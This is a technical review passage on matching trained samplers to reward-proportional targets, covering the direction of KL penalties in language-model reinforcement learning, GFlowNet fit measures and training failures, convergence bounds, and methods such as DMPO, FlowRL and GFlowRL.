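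### The penalty towards the reference model is another choice

Part of the dispute concerns a different divergence, the one between the policy and the reference model. Changing the direction of this penalty changes the target itself. With a reverse-KL penalty, the optimum is the familiar ref(x) × exp(βr(x)) / Z. With a forward-KL penalty of weight 1/β, Huang and colleagues derive

ref(x) / (β × [λ − r(x)])

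where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the earlier outputs A, B and C, with scores of 5, 4 and 1 and reference probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. At β = 10, the reverse-KL penalty leaves B with 0.04%, and the forward-KL penalty leaves it with 8%. The forward penalty is therefore much kinder to slightly worse answers, but it doesn't rule out concentration. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy still takes almost everything if the reward gap is large enough relative to the penalty. In this example, everything other than A has at most 0.9/β of the probability, so at β = 1,000 it has less than 0.1%.

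Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, make the strongest practical case for forward-KL penalties. They found that models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with none, still solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. Their forward-KL method improved on GRPO in both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of success in several attempts. But it applies the penalty only to prompts the original model already did well on, and drops it for harder ones. Since the forward-KL term trains on stored answers to the easy prompts, part of the benefit may come from selectively rehearsing old skills.

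Other experiments disagree about the direction:

- *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL better as a penalty towards the reference model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the answers more random than was useful.
- *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) penalized distance from the policy that had generated the current batch. Forward KL trained more steadily but finished with lower performance.
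- *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but towards a modified version of the current policy that was only a rough guide.

These results don't contradict each other because they concern three different comparison distributions. They show that the term "mass-covering" is a poor guide unless it specifies which distribution's mass is covered. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model learning a new task. Forward KL, in supervised training, can move probability away from an old skill to cover the new examples, while reverse KL can move the model towards the new task without affecting the old skill.

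In the conference version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) change the rewards instead, so that the target gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions. They report that this works with either penalty and that both penalties fail without it.

### What *Beyond Mode Collapse* compares

Li, Li and colleagues published their group-matching method, DMPO, in May 2026. For each prompt, it samples eight answers and gives each a target share proportional to exp(βr(x)), with β = 15. Three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have target shares of about 82%, 18% and 0.2%. DMPO computes the model's own shares from each answer's average log-probability per token, so long answers aren't penalized for their length. It then adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

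The main tests used ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. These problems have many valid answers. The score compares the quality of each answer with that of a standard algorithm's answer, and invalid answers score zero.

| Method | Quality, puzzles with images | Quality, text puzzles | Average accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.4% | 40.1% | 42.5% |
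| GSPO | 39.7% | 41.2% | 42.1% |
| FlowRL | 38.9% | – | 40.2% |
| DMPO | 43.1% | 43.9% | 44.5% |

With 16 attempts at each image puzzle, DMPO reached a quality of 58.3%, compared with 51.9% for GRPO. This suggests that DMPO's extra attempts produced better solutions rather than repeating one, but the evidence for variety is indirect. DMPO's outputs had lower entropy than GRPO's. Its answers also stayed near 400 tokens while GRPO's shrank from about 600 to under 200, so longer reasoning could account for some of the improvement.

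The comparison shows that adding this loss to GRPO helped on these tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so their objective was plain reward maximization, and DMPO changed both the objective and the measure of mismatch. FlowRL has a proportional target, but it also differs from DMPO in its reference model term and its learned Z. DMPO's loss is also a squared error rather than forward KL. Li, Li and colleagues justify it as an approximation to KL when the two distributions are close, but forward and reverse KL have the same approximation there.

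The per-token average changes the target too. If the loss reached zero, answers scoring 0.9 and 0.8 would differ by 1.5 in average log-probability per token. For two answers of 400 tokens, the total difference would be 600, so the model would almost never produce the worse one. The paper's claim that a perfect match makes the model sample in proportion to exp(βr(x)) therefore doesn't hold for complete answers. The GRPO term and limited training presumably keep the model far from that extreme.

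In the ablations on the image puzzles, the matching loss alone scored 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO alone, so the improvement required both. With both, raising β from 15 to 20 lowered the score to 38.2%, which erased the gain. The tables don't report the spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether this drop reflects sensitivity to β or noise in the scores.

### One algorithm with four divergences

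Kruszewski and colleagues ran a fairer test on formal mathematical proofs, keeping the target and the algorithm fixed and changing only the divergence. Models trained with settings near forward KL solved the most theorems at least once in 256 attempts, while those trained near reverse KL were the most accurate in a single attempt.

In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) tested how well forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared error reproduce specified proportions. Their targets covered five categories of answer, such as the language the model writes a solution in. One target gave every category 20%, and the other gave three categories a third each and excluded the other two.

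On simple questions with five equally correct answers, training on forward KL gave the best fit in all 16 combinations of prompt type, target and measure, and training on squared error gave the worst in 14. Forward KL roughly halved the mismatch on the uniform target even when the mismatch was measured by squared error. The forward KL weight grows as a wanted category becomes rare, while the squared-error weight has an upper limit.

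The order changed when the model also had to solve problems correctly. On two mathematics datasets and one programming dataset, reverse KL fitted best in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. The largest gap was on the programming dataset with two languages excluded, where the mismatch was 0.006 for reverse KL and 0.095 for squared error. On one uniform target, the four results were too close to rank. Kulkarni and colleagues don't identify what caused the reversal. Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever produces a category whose target is zero, so when using it they had to give the excluded categories a small positive target.

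All four versions were less accurate than training on correctness alone, by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points. In some runs, a category that the target included fell below 2% of answers. Once all the answers in a group belong to the same category, they receive the same matching reward, and subtracting the group average cancels it.

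## How closely trained samplers match their target

A GFlowNet samples exactly in proportion to reward if its loss is zero on every trajectory. In practice, training stops before the loss reaches zero, leaving some error on the trajectories used in training and an unknown error on the rest. The apparent gap between the sampler's distribution and its target depends on the measure, and the easiest measures can make a poor sampler look good.

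### Measuring the fit

The most direct measure is the total variation, which is half the sum, over all objects, of the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and the target probability. It equals the share of probability that would have to move between objects to match the target. In the {a,b} example, the path-counting error produces {a,b} 67% of the time instead of 50%, so the total variation is 0.17. Computing it requires the reward of every object, so it works only in small spaces. It also requires the sampler's probability of each object, which is a sum over all routes to that object. If an object x has too many routes, the sum can be estimated by sampling a few backward walks from x and averaging P_F(τ)/P_B(τ | x) over them.

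In larger spaces, researchers usually use one of three substitutes. They correlate the sampler's log-probabilities for some objects with the objects' log-rewards, count the modes the sampler has found, or compare the mean reward of its samples with that of an exact sampler. An exact sampler produces x with probability R(x)/Z, so its mean reward is the sum of R(x)² divided by Z. For outputs A, B and C with rewards of 5, 4 and 1, this mean is 42/10, or 4.2. The table shows all four measures for an exact sampler and three faulty ones, with A and B as the modes.

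| Sampler | A | B | C | Total variation | Correlation of logs | A and B both in 1,000 samples? | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 | 1 | Yes | 4.2 |
| Proportional to R² | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.10 | 1 | Yes | 4.5 |
| Nearly always A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.48 | 0.61 | Almost certainly | 4.95 |
| Never B | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.40 | Undefined | No | 4.2 |

The sampler that nearly always picks A gets a perfect score for finding modes, although it produces B only a fortieth as often as it should. The sampler that never picks B has exactly the right mean. The correlation is the same whether a sampler draws in proportion to R or R², because squaring the rewards just doubles their logarithms, but the slope of a fitted line differs. On a molecule task in the first GFlowNet paper, the slope was 0.58 instead of the correct 1, so a molecule with ten times the reward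 appeared only about four times as often.

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, criticize two popular measures in particular. One is the number of high-reward objects found during training. The other, often called accuracy, is the mean sampled reward divided by the correct mean and capped at 1, so a sampler that always picked A would score 100%. They propose a test that takes random subsets of the objects and compares the proportions within each subset. For the subset {B, C}, the target proportions are 80/20, while the sampler that nearly always picks A gives 50/50. Z cancels, so nobody has to compute it. They report that the result closely tracks the true error at as little as a thousandth of the computing cost.

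### Too much weight on poor objects

Early GFlowNet papers mostly counted how many good and varied objects the samplers found, and few checked whether they sampled objects in proportion to reward. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), Shen and colleagues checked this on five tasks with a known mean reward. Two tasks were to generate short DNA strings, with rewards from laboratory measurements of how strongly each string binds to a protein (SIX6 or PHO4). Two others were to build small molecules, and the last was to fill a bag with letters.

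Trajectory balance fell short of the correct mean on both DNA tasks. SIX6 has only 65,536 possible strings, and the sampler drew 800,000 during training, so a lack of data can hardly explain the shortfall. Shen and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is taking probability away from low-reward objects. An untrained policy chooses its steps almost at random, and most of what it builds has low reward. Researchers often raise the reward to a power between 3 and 10, which makes the task harder by moving the target further from this starting point.

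They tested three remedies, adding one at a time:

- Prioritized replay draws a fixed share of each batch of stored objects from those with the highest rewards.
- A different network design scores a step by looking at the state it leads to as well as the current state.
- The substructure guide, described earlier, directs more flow through parts that high-reward objects share.

In the table, a number of rounds shows how long the sampler took to reach the correct mean. A percentage means the sampler never reached it, and gives its final mean relative to the correct one.

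| Training | Bag | SIX6 | PHO4 | QM9 molecules | sEH molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 13,820 rounds | 98.0% | 78.3% | 8,405 rounds | 45,840 rounds |
| With replay | 20,575 rounds | 97.3% | 80.2% | 4,735 rounds | 19,390 rounds |
| With replay and new design | 8,880 rounds | 97.2% | 79.6% | 5,630 rounds | 9,920 rounds |
| With all three | 7,440 rounds | 4,560 rounds | 73% | 98.5% | 5,570 rounds |

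Using all three remedies together cut the time on the sEH task by a factor of eight, and only this combination reached the correct mean on SIX6. On PHO4, no method came close to the correct mean, and the guide made the result worse. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the mean can be right while every individual probability is wrong. They also compared the full distribution of sampled rewards with the target's and found little difference when the means agreed. That comparison would still not detect a sampler that produced only one of two objects with equal rewards.

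### Objects that never appeared in training

In a large space, training covers a tiny fraction of the objects, and the probability that the sampler gives to the rest depends on how the network generalizes. Atanackovic and Bengio studied this in 2024 with all graphs of up to seven nodes in two colours, a space of 72,296 states. They hid some graphs of at least six nodes from training, along with everything a sampler could build from them. This is a harder test than hiding graphs at random, because the training data contains fewer graphs similar to the hidden ones.

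To find out what makes generalization possible, Atanackovic and Bengio trained networks to predict the correct forward policy directly. They then shuffled the rewards among the graphs, which destroys any pattern in the rewards but keeps the pattern of which graphs lead to which. They also replaced the policy with random numbers, which removes both patterns. The more a network relies on patterns instead of memorizing, the harder the scrambled versions should be for it to learn. They conclude that flows have a structure that helps networks generalize. They also found that a constant reward, under which every graph should be equally likely, was only slightly easier to learn than the other rewards, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the state graph.

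Off-policy training can harm the sampler, but researchers found that the reward its flows imply for each object stayed fairly accurate when the training data changed. A network may therefore estimate an object's reward fairly well and still produce that object with the wrong frequency.

The choice of backward policy also matters, although it doesn't affect how often each finished object is sampled if the loss is zero on every route. *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two objects. The first has a reward of 1 and three routes, and the second has a reward of 1/2 and one route. Suppose training has covered one route to each. A uniform backward policy assigns a flow of 1/3 to the first object's known route and 1/2 to the second's. A sampler that matches these flows and gives the other routes no flow has zero loss on the routes covered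 in training, but it produces the first object 40% of the time instead of 67%.

Jang and colleagues train the backward policy to favour routes that have appeared in training. The first object's known route then carries nearly all of its reward, and the network samples the objects in the right proportions. They report better fits and more high-reward discoveries across eight benchmarks. The substructure guide also uses the freedom to choose how flow is divided among routes, but for a different reason. If letters can join a string at either end, a ten-letter string has seven four-letter pieces through which the flow can pass. Under a uniform backward policy, a piece that makes the string valuable gets only a seventh of the flow, on average over its possible positions. Training therefore does little to encourage the network to try that piece in new strings.

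### How local errors spread

An error in one choice affects every object that the choice leads to. In a binary tree with ten levels of choices and 1,024 equally rewarded objects, a sampler that splits 2:1 instead of evenly at the first choice has a total variation distance of 17% from the target. If it makes the same error only at a single state just before the last choice, the distance is 0.03%.

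da Silva and colleagues prove bounds for any graph. Suppose all flows are correct except for a surplus δ that enters one branch, on top of a correct total of Z, and continues to the objects beyond it. The total variation is then at least

δ/(Z+δ) × (1 − target share of all objects reachable through the branch)

and at most

δ/(Z+δ) × (1 − target share of the least likely of those objects)

If the surplus is 10% of the enlarged total and the branch leads to half of the target, the error is between 5% and 10%. The error is smallest when the surplus spreads over the branch in the correct proportions, and largest when it all goes to its least likely object.

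Their remedy is a version of detailed balance that gives early steps less weight, dividing the weight of each step by the number of finished objects still reachable after it. This prevents early steps from dominating the loss, as they otherwise did on two of the four tasks, evolutionary trees and sets. The weighting may also help because correct early flows depend on correct later ones. Training was faster than with ordinary detailed balance on those two tasks and about as fast on the other two, sequences and grids.

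Some errors remain no matter how long training lasts, because the network can't represent the right policy. GFlowNets that build graphs often use a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. In a ring of six identical atoms, every atom gets the same description. If the next step adds a bond across the ring, joining opposite atoms creates two four-atom rings, while skipping just one atom creates a triangle and a five-atom ring. A policy that scores a bond using only the descriptions of its two ends must give all these bonds the same probability, whatever the rewards.

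da Silva and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate any distribution over trees, but that they can't sample correctly from some simple targets over other graphs. Their solution is to show the policy a description of each graph that the next step could produce. The network design from 2023 used much the same idea. Shen and colleagues thought that it added no expressive power, but for graph networks it can.

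### Regions the sampler rarely visits

Training can correct the balance only on trajectories that occur in it. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, explain the consequence by splitting the average loss into two parts:

P(easy) × average loss on easy trajectories + P(hard) × average loss on hard trajectories

As the sampler learns the easy region, the first part disappears. The second part is small because P(hard) is small, even if the errors in the hard region are huge.

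Suppose the hard region holds half of the target, but the sampler reaches it only once in 10,000 trajectories. With on-policy trajectory balance, Ẑ settles near Z/2, the total reward in the easy region, and the residuals there are almost zero. In the hard region, the residual is log 0.0001, or −9.2, and its square is 85. The average loss is only 0.0085, although half of the target is missing. Choosing some steps at random helps, but not much on long trajectories. If reaching a mode takes 20 correct choices, each between two options, random steps succeed about once in a million attempts.

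Boosted GFlowNets train several samplers in sequence. Once the first is trained, the method freezes it and estimates how much of each object's reward it already accounts for by averaging Ẑ × P_F(τ)/P_B(τ | x) over backward walks. The next sampler trains on the remaining reward. In the example, almost none remains in the easy region, so the second sampler can learn the hard region without the easy one dominating its data. Its Ẑ also approaches Z/2. To generate an object, the user picks a sampler with probability proportional to its Ẑ and runs it.

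If the frozen sampler overestimates a reward, the remainder is negative and has no logarithm. A variant of the loss avoids this by adding the frozen estimate to the new sampler's flow and comparing the sum with the full reward. Dall'Antonia and colleagues also prove that once the existing samplers account for all of the reward, the best value of Ẑ for a new one is zero, so it would never be picked. On synthetic targets, the error of a single sampler levelled off after it had fitted the easy modes, while the boosted versions kept improving. But the new sampler still has to find the hard region on its own, and evaluating the older ones takes extra computation.

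In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) get a similar effect from a single sampler by changing the update. Standard training treats the sampled trajectories as fixed data. Accounting for the policy's effect on which trajectories are sampled would add a term to the gradient. This term could reduce the average loss by steering the policy away from trajectories with large errors, without correcting those errors. Reversing the term's sign makes the policy sample such trajectories more often. But some of them have large errors because they are already sampled too often, and sampling them even more would make the problem worse.

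Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, therefore applies the reversed term only to trajectories that are too rare, which have a negative residual δ. Ordinary trajectory balance pushes up the log-probability of such a trajectory with weight −2δ, and the new method adds δ² to that weight. At δ = −0.1, the weight barely changes, from 0.20 to 0.21. At δ = −9.2, it rises from 18 to 103. A rare discovery thus has a much larger effect, but the sampler must still make it first. In a simplified setting where each trajectory has its own parameter and the averages are exact, on-policy training with this method always converges to the target.

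The clearest test used a 31-by-31 grid on which the reward forms two rings around the starting point. The outer ring holds about 80% of the reward, so a sampler confined to the inner ring would have a total variation distance of about 0.8 from the target. Over four runs, the final distance averaged 0.639 for trajectory balance and 0.110 for Negative Reinforce Dynamics. Negative Reinforce Dynamics also had the lowest average error on the other three grid tasks, even compared with methods that train a second model to explore, although one of those methods came close on a target with eight peaks.

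On a peptide task, the new method found 11,637 distinct sequences that passed a computational screen, compared with 111 for trajectory balance. ACE, which trains a second sampler on regions the first one neglects, found 2,674 but did best in one of the four runs. These mode counts don't show whether the methods sample in proportion to reward. On some other sequence tasks, methods with a second model found better objects.

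The 2023 results now seem to reflect how researchers trained GFlowNets more than a fixed limit of GFlowNets themselves. On the ring task, a small change to the update removed most of the error. It is unclear whether this change would also close the gap on PHO4, because the 2026 paper tests fit only on grids. The paper also doesn't compare the new update with boosting.

### What a small loss guarantees

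In October 2026, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved how far a sampler can be from its target at a given loss. For trajectory balance, with L as the average squared residual on the training data, the result is

forward KL + reverse KL ≤ c × √(C × L)

Here c is the total absolute difference between the sampler's and the target's trajectory probabilities, which is at most 2. C measures coverage as the largest factor by which any trajectory's share of that difference exceeds its share of the training data. Similar bounds hold for flow matching and detailed balance, with states or steps in place of trajectories.

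In the example with the neglected region, c is about 1 and L is 0.0085. The hard region accounts for half of the difference but only 0.01% of the training data, so C is about 5,000. The bound on the sum of the two divergences is then 6.5, and the actual sum is 4.6. If C were 1, the same loss would give a bound below 0.1. A small loss is therefore good evidence of a close fit only if the training data cover the trajectories on which the sampler and the target disagree.

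The second result concerns training that has stopped making progress because the gradient is zero. Hu and colleagues split the residuals into a part that small changes to the parameters could reduce and a part that they can't. The gradient depends only on the first part. If ε is an upper limit on the size of the second, then

forward KL + reverse KL ≤ c × (√C × ε + (M/λ) × size of the gradient)

The constant M limits how strongly the parameters affect the residuals where the sampler and the target differ. The constant λ must be positive, which rules out errors that parameter changes could correct but that barely affect the gradient. If every state or step in a finite graph has its own parameter, ε is zero, and training can't get stuck at a wrong distribution as long as the other conditions hold. There is no such guarantee with a neural network. In the ring of six atoms, the policy can't give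 the two kinds of bond different probabilities, so the gradient may vanish while the error remains.

The third result gives a rate of convergence. If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, the expected loss after T updates is at most a constant times (ε² + 1/T), and the expected sum of the divergences is at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T). Four times as many updates would halve the 1/√T term, but only a more suitable network can reduce ε. An earlier analysis, *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), used losses without the logarithm, which penalize missing trajectories far less. When a trajectory has a ten-thousandth of its proper flow, the squared relative error is about 1, compared with 85 for the squared logarithm.

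The rate holds when the training data come from a fixed source or change slowly enough with the policy. Replay and a constant share of random exploration make the second condition easier to satisfy. The backward policy may stay fixed or learn from the balance loss. If it learns from a separate objective, as in the method of Jang and colleagues, its updates must shrink faster than 1/t for the guarantee to hold, and at least as fast as 1/t^1.5 to keep the same rate.

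All of this requires C to stay below a fixed limit throughout training, so the convergence proof assumes that exploration has succeeded. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage and the condition on λ still need to be checked for neural networks in practice. Calculating C exactly would require knowing where the sampler differs from the target, which is what someone checking the loss is trying to learn.

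## Sampling plans and chains of reasoning

A plan is a sequence of steps, so a sampler that builds objects step by step can also produce plans. The designer has to decide whether two routes to the same result count as two outputs or one, because that choice changes the target distribution.

Suppose a robot arm has to rearrange some blocks, and one two-move plan and six four-move plans all reach the goal. If each plan is a separate output with a reward of 1, the short plan appears only 14% of the time, because the long plans outnumber it six to one. If every move after the second divides the reward by three, the short plan's share rises to 60%. If the output is instead the final arrangement, all seven plans lead to the same output, and the backward policy determines how often each plan occurs.

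The designer can make each plan a separate output by including the full history in the state. The graph is then a tree and needs no correction for multiple routes. Text written from left to right already has this structure, so the chain of reasoning a language model writes to work through a problem before answering is a plan of this kind. But the user may care only about the final answer, and an answer's share is the sum of the shares of all the chains that end in it. Two equally correct answers can therefore appear with very different frequencies.

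### Schedules and delivery routes

A compiler, which prepares a program to run on a chip, decides when each operation runs and on which processor. Some operations need the results of others, and these dependencies form a computation graph. Timing every possible schedule on the real chip is too slow, so compilers rely on models that estimate running time, and these estimates can be wrong. In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, David Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore sampled schedules with probability proportional to a proxy reward.

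Suppose a cost model predicts 10, 10.5 and 14 milliseconds for three schedules whose true times are 13, 11 and 14. A maximizer would choose the first. A small sample would probably include the second, and timing the sampled schedules on the chip would show that it is the fastest. The same argument applies in drug discovery, where candidates are tested in a laboratory instead of on a chip. Each computation graph has its own Z, but the scheduling method avoids learning it by using the variance loss described earlier, which compares several schedules for the same graph.

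More recently, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DEG*, use trajectory balance to train a sampler that plans delivery routes by repeatedly choosing the next customer to visit. The reward falls exponentially with the total distance, so a plan that is one unit shorter has 2.7 times the reward. The loss uses a noisy score for each leg of the journey in place of backward probabilities. These scores don't add up to 1, so they change the target, unlike an ordinary backward policy.

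By the end of training, the scores are pure noise. If one vehicle visits everyone, every tour has the same number of legs, so the noise affects all tours equally and the target is again R(x)/Z. With several vehicles, each extra route adds a leg and multiplies the target by a constant below 1. With the noise and limits used in DEG, this constant is about 1/150,000, so among plans of equal distance the sampler should almost always choose the one with the fewest routes. A company that pays for every vehicle might want this preference, but it isn't part of the stated reward.

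### When chance decides part of the outcome

In all these examples, the planner knows where each step leads. Suppose instead that a driver can take a side road, which always earns a reward of 1, or a motorway, which is clear half of the time (reward 4) and jammed half of the time (reward 1). Sampling the three outcomes in proportion to reward would require a clear motorway 67% of the time and a jam 17%. No policy can achieve this, because the motorway is equally likely to be clear or jammed.

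In *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks*, Pan and colleagues (2023) split each step into the policy's choice of action and the environment's response, and train a second model to predict the response so that the balance condition can account for the odds. In the example, half of the flow into the motorway should equal 4 for a clear trip and 1 for a jam, so the flow would have to be both 8 and 2. A squared logarithmic loss is lowest at their geometric mean, 4, so the sampler takes the motorway 80% of the time and the loss stays above zero. Choosing roads in proportion to their expected rewards, 2.5 for the motorway and 1 for the other road, would mean taking the motorway 71% of the time. Even with a perfect model of the environment's responses, the designer still has to choose another target when the original one can't be reached.

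The same problem arises when a language model directs other programs whose replies it can't control. In *SkillFlow*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a supervisor model that chooses actions for a fixed executor model to carry out. The supervisor is meant to choose each sequence of actions with probability proportional to a power of the reward, given the executor's replies. The loss compares the supervisor's probability for each action with that of a second trained model, which has also seen the reply. A large difference between the two marks a step that looks better or worse in hindsight.

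However, zero loss makes the probability of a plan proportional to its reward times the second model's probabilities, which can offset differences in reward. In the driving example, the second model could give the motorway a probability of 1/4 after a clear trip and 1 after a jam. The loss could then be zero whether the supervisor took the motorway half of the time or 90% of the time.

### Hidden reasoning and puzzle plans

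Early work on language models used the model's own probabilities as the reward. Edward Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, trained a model to sample the hidden reasoning that could connect a question to an answer. The reward for a chain of reasoning is

R(chain) = p(chain | question) × p(answer | question, chain)

and its sum over all chains is the probability of the answer given the question, which is Z. Suppose the original model makes a quick guess 30% of the time, which leads to the known answer in 10% of cases, and reasons carefully 5% of the time, which leads to it in 90% of cases. The rewards are 0.03 and 0.045. The careful chain is therefore 1.5 times as likely as the guess under the target, although the original model writes it only a sixth as often.

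In *Flow of Reasoning* (2024), Yu and colleagues studied problems with several valid solutions, including block-stacking plans and number puzzles. Each step is a complete move or line of reasoning instead of a single token. Their method uses trajectory balance with one trainable estimate of log Z for all problems, although Z depends on each problem's difficulty. With a pass-or-fail score and β = 15, log Z is about 10.4 if the reference model succeeds 1% of the time and 14.9 if it succeeds 90% of the time, so a single estimate can't be right for both.

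### FlowRL's target and loss

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to chains of reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens. They start from a target proportional to exp(βr(x)) and multiply it by the reference model's probability, so the target used in training is ref(x) × exp(βr(x)) / Z. Without the reference model's probability, meaningless text would get the same weight as a sound argument if both ended in the right answer.

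Each question has its own Z, so a small three-layer network estimates log Z from the language model's internal representation of the question. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens, and its gradient can grow with the length until training becomes unstable. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens, L. The loss for one answer is

w × (log Ẑ + (1/L) log [π(x)/ref(x)] − βr̂)²

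where π(x) is the probability of the answer under the model being trained. The importance weight w is the ratio of this probability to the one under the slightly older model that wrote the answer, kept within a narrow range around 1. The model writes eight answers to each question, and r̂ is an answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight are right, r̂ is 1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

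As in DMPO, averaging over tokens makes the target much sharper. At β = 15, zero loss in this example would require the average log-ratio per token to differ by 30 between right and wrong answers. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the total difference would be 30,000, compared with 30 if the loss didn't divide by length. Both targets almost exclude wrong answers, but no realistic training run could come close to a difference of 30,000. The target also changes as the model improves, because the gap in r̂ between a right and a wrong answer falls from 3 when one of eight answers is right to 2 when four are.

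We can compare this loss with GRPO by taking its gradient. Apart from a constant factor, the push on the average log-probability per token of an answer is

w × (r̂ − (log Ẑ)/β − (1/β) × (1/L) log [π(x)/ref(x)])

The first term is GRPO's usual advantage. The second is a baseline, as in on-policy trajectory balance generally. The third penalizes drift from the reference model, with a weight of 1/15 per token. FlowRL is therefore close to GRPO with a KL penalty, and the third term is the one that makes the target proportional. This term is very small early in training. If a typical token has become 10% more likely than under the reference model, the term is about 0.006, compared with 1 for the advantage.

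Whether the baselines had a KL penalty therefore matters. If PPO and GRPO also had one, their target was also the reference model times an exponential of the score, and FlowRL differed from them mainly in the size of the penalty and other training details. Zhu and colleagues include a penalty in their formula for GRPO but don't give its weight, stating only that the baselines follow the official recipes of veRL, the training library they used. They also show that their own objective maximizes reward, entropy and the reference model's log-probability together, which is the usual KL-penalized objective. The 2025 version of their abstract contrasts FlowRL with "maximizing rewards", which the ICLR 2026 version changes to "solely maximizing rewards".

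### FlowRL's results

Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on programming. The baselines were GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++ (a simpler policy gradient method). All methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The table gives the average accuracy of 16 answers per problem across six mathematics benchmarks. For the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it also gives the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

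| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench, average | LiveCodeBench, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% | 30.5% | 52.7% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 52.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 56.3% |

FlowRL had the highest average in every column, but not the highest score on every benchmark. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7B model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. The gains came mostly from three other sets, MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad. The GRPO baseline may also have been weak, since it lowered the 32B model's accuracy on Minerva from 27.0% to 19.0%.

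Other researchers found a smaller advantage for FlowRL, or none. In the DISA experiments described earlier, FlowRL beat GRPO by only 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B, and in the mathematics tests in *Beyond Mode Collapse* it was 2.3 points behind.

Zhu and colleagues also varied β on the 7B model. Average accuracy was 31.3% at β = 5, 34.4% at 10, 35.6% at 15 and 35.1% at 30. At β = 5, where the penalty is three times as strong as at 15, FlowRL did worse than GRPO. Removing the importance weights lowered accuracy even more, to 26.7%, a drop almost three times as large as FlowRL's lead over GRPO.

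### GFlowRL replaces the learned Z

Liu, Xu and colleagues (July 2026) argued in *GFlowRL* that FlowRL's network for log Z is useless and makes training unstable. The language model starts with billions of trained parameters and needs only a few hundred updates. In that time, the Z network has to learn how hard each question is, starting from random values.

To test this, they replaced the learned log Ẑ with random numbers with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, chosen to match the values the network had produced. On the 7B model, average accuracy was 36.19% with random numbers and 35.63% with the learned estimate. Accuracy changed so little because r̂ has a standard deviation of 1 and βr̂ has one of 15, so random numbers of size 1 hardly affect the total loss. Subtracting the group's average also already supplies most of the baseline that log Ẑ would otherwise provide.

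On the 32B model, however, the learned estimate did better, with 48.39% against 44.73% for random numbers. Liu and colleagues describe the random version as less stable across benchmarks at this size, but conclude that the learned estimate offers almost no benefit. Their accuracy tables don't include the spread across repeated runs, so either difference could be partly noise.

The evidence of instability is clearer. In FlowRL's public training log, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. For GRPO and GFlowRL, it never rose above about 6. It is less certain that the Z network caused the instability. Estimates of about 0.5 can't dominate terms of size 15, so the explosions must have come from rare extreme values, from the gradient of the Z network itself, or from another part of FlowRL. Measuring gradient norms with random log Ẑ would help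 distinguish these possibilities, but Liu and colleagues report them only for FlowRL, GFlowRL and GRPO.

GFlowRL instead computes log Ẑ for each question as the average, over the group of answers, of

βr(x) + log ref(x) − log π(x)

and treats it as a constant. This is the batch estimate that also appears in the variance loss for scheduling. As described earlier, such an average falls short of log Z by the reverse KL until the model fits its target. If β = 8, half of the answers are right, and the model still equals the reference model, the average is 4, while the true log Z is 7.3.

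GFlowRL also limits the flow gap, the amount by which an answer's balance condition fails before the update, so that an answer with a large gap doesn't dominate the update. The gap can be at most ε_high above zero and ε_low below it, with ε_low smaller. Liu and colleagues intend this to leave more room for raising the probability of rare correct answers than for lowering that of common ones. The loss as written does the opposite, because a negative gap means that an answer is too rare, and the limit is tighter for negative gaps.

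The limits may also remove most of the information about the target. The paper's table of settings lists 0.2 and 0.28 under the same two symbols. If these are the limits on the flow gap, then at the default β of 8, in any group of 16 that contains both right and wrong answers, every answer starts with a gap beyond them. The right answers then all get the same push upwards and the wrong answers all get the same push downwards, however far each is from its target probability. This would fit the finding that β made little difference, with accuracy between 37.2% and 38.2% for every value tested from 1 to 10.

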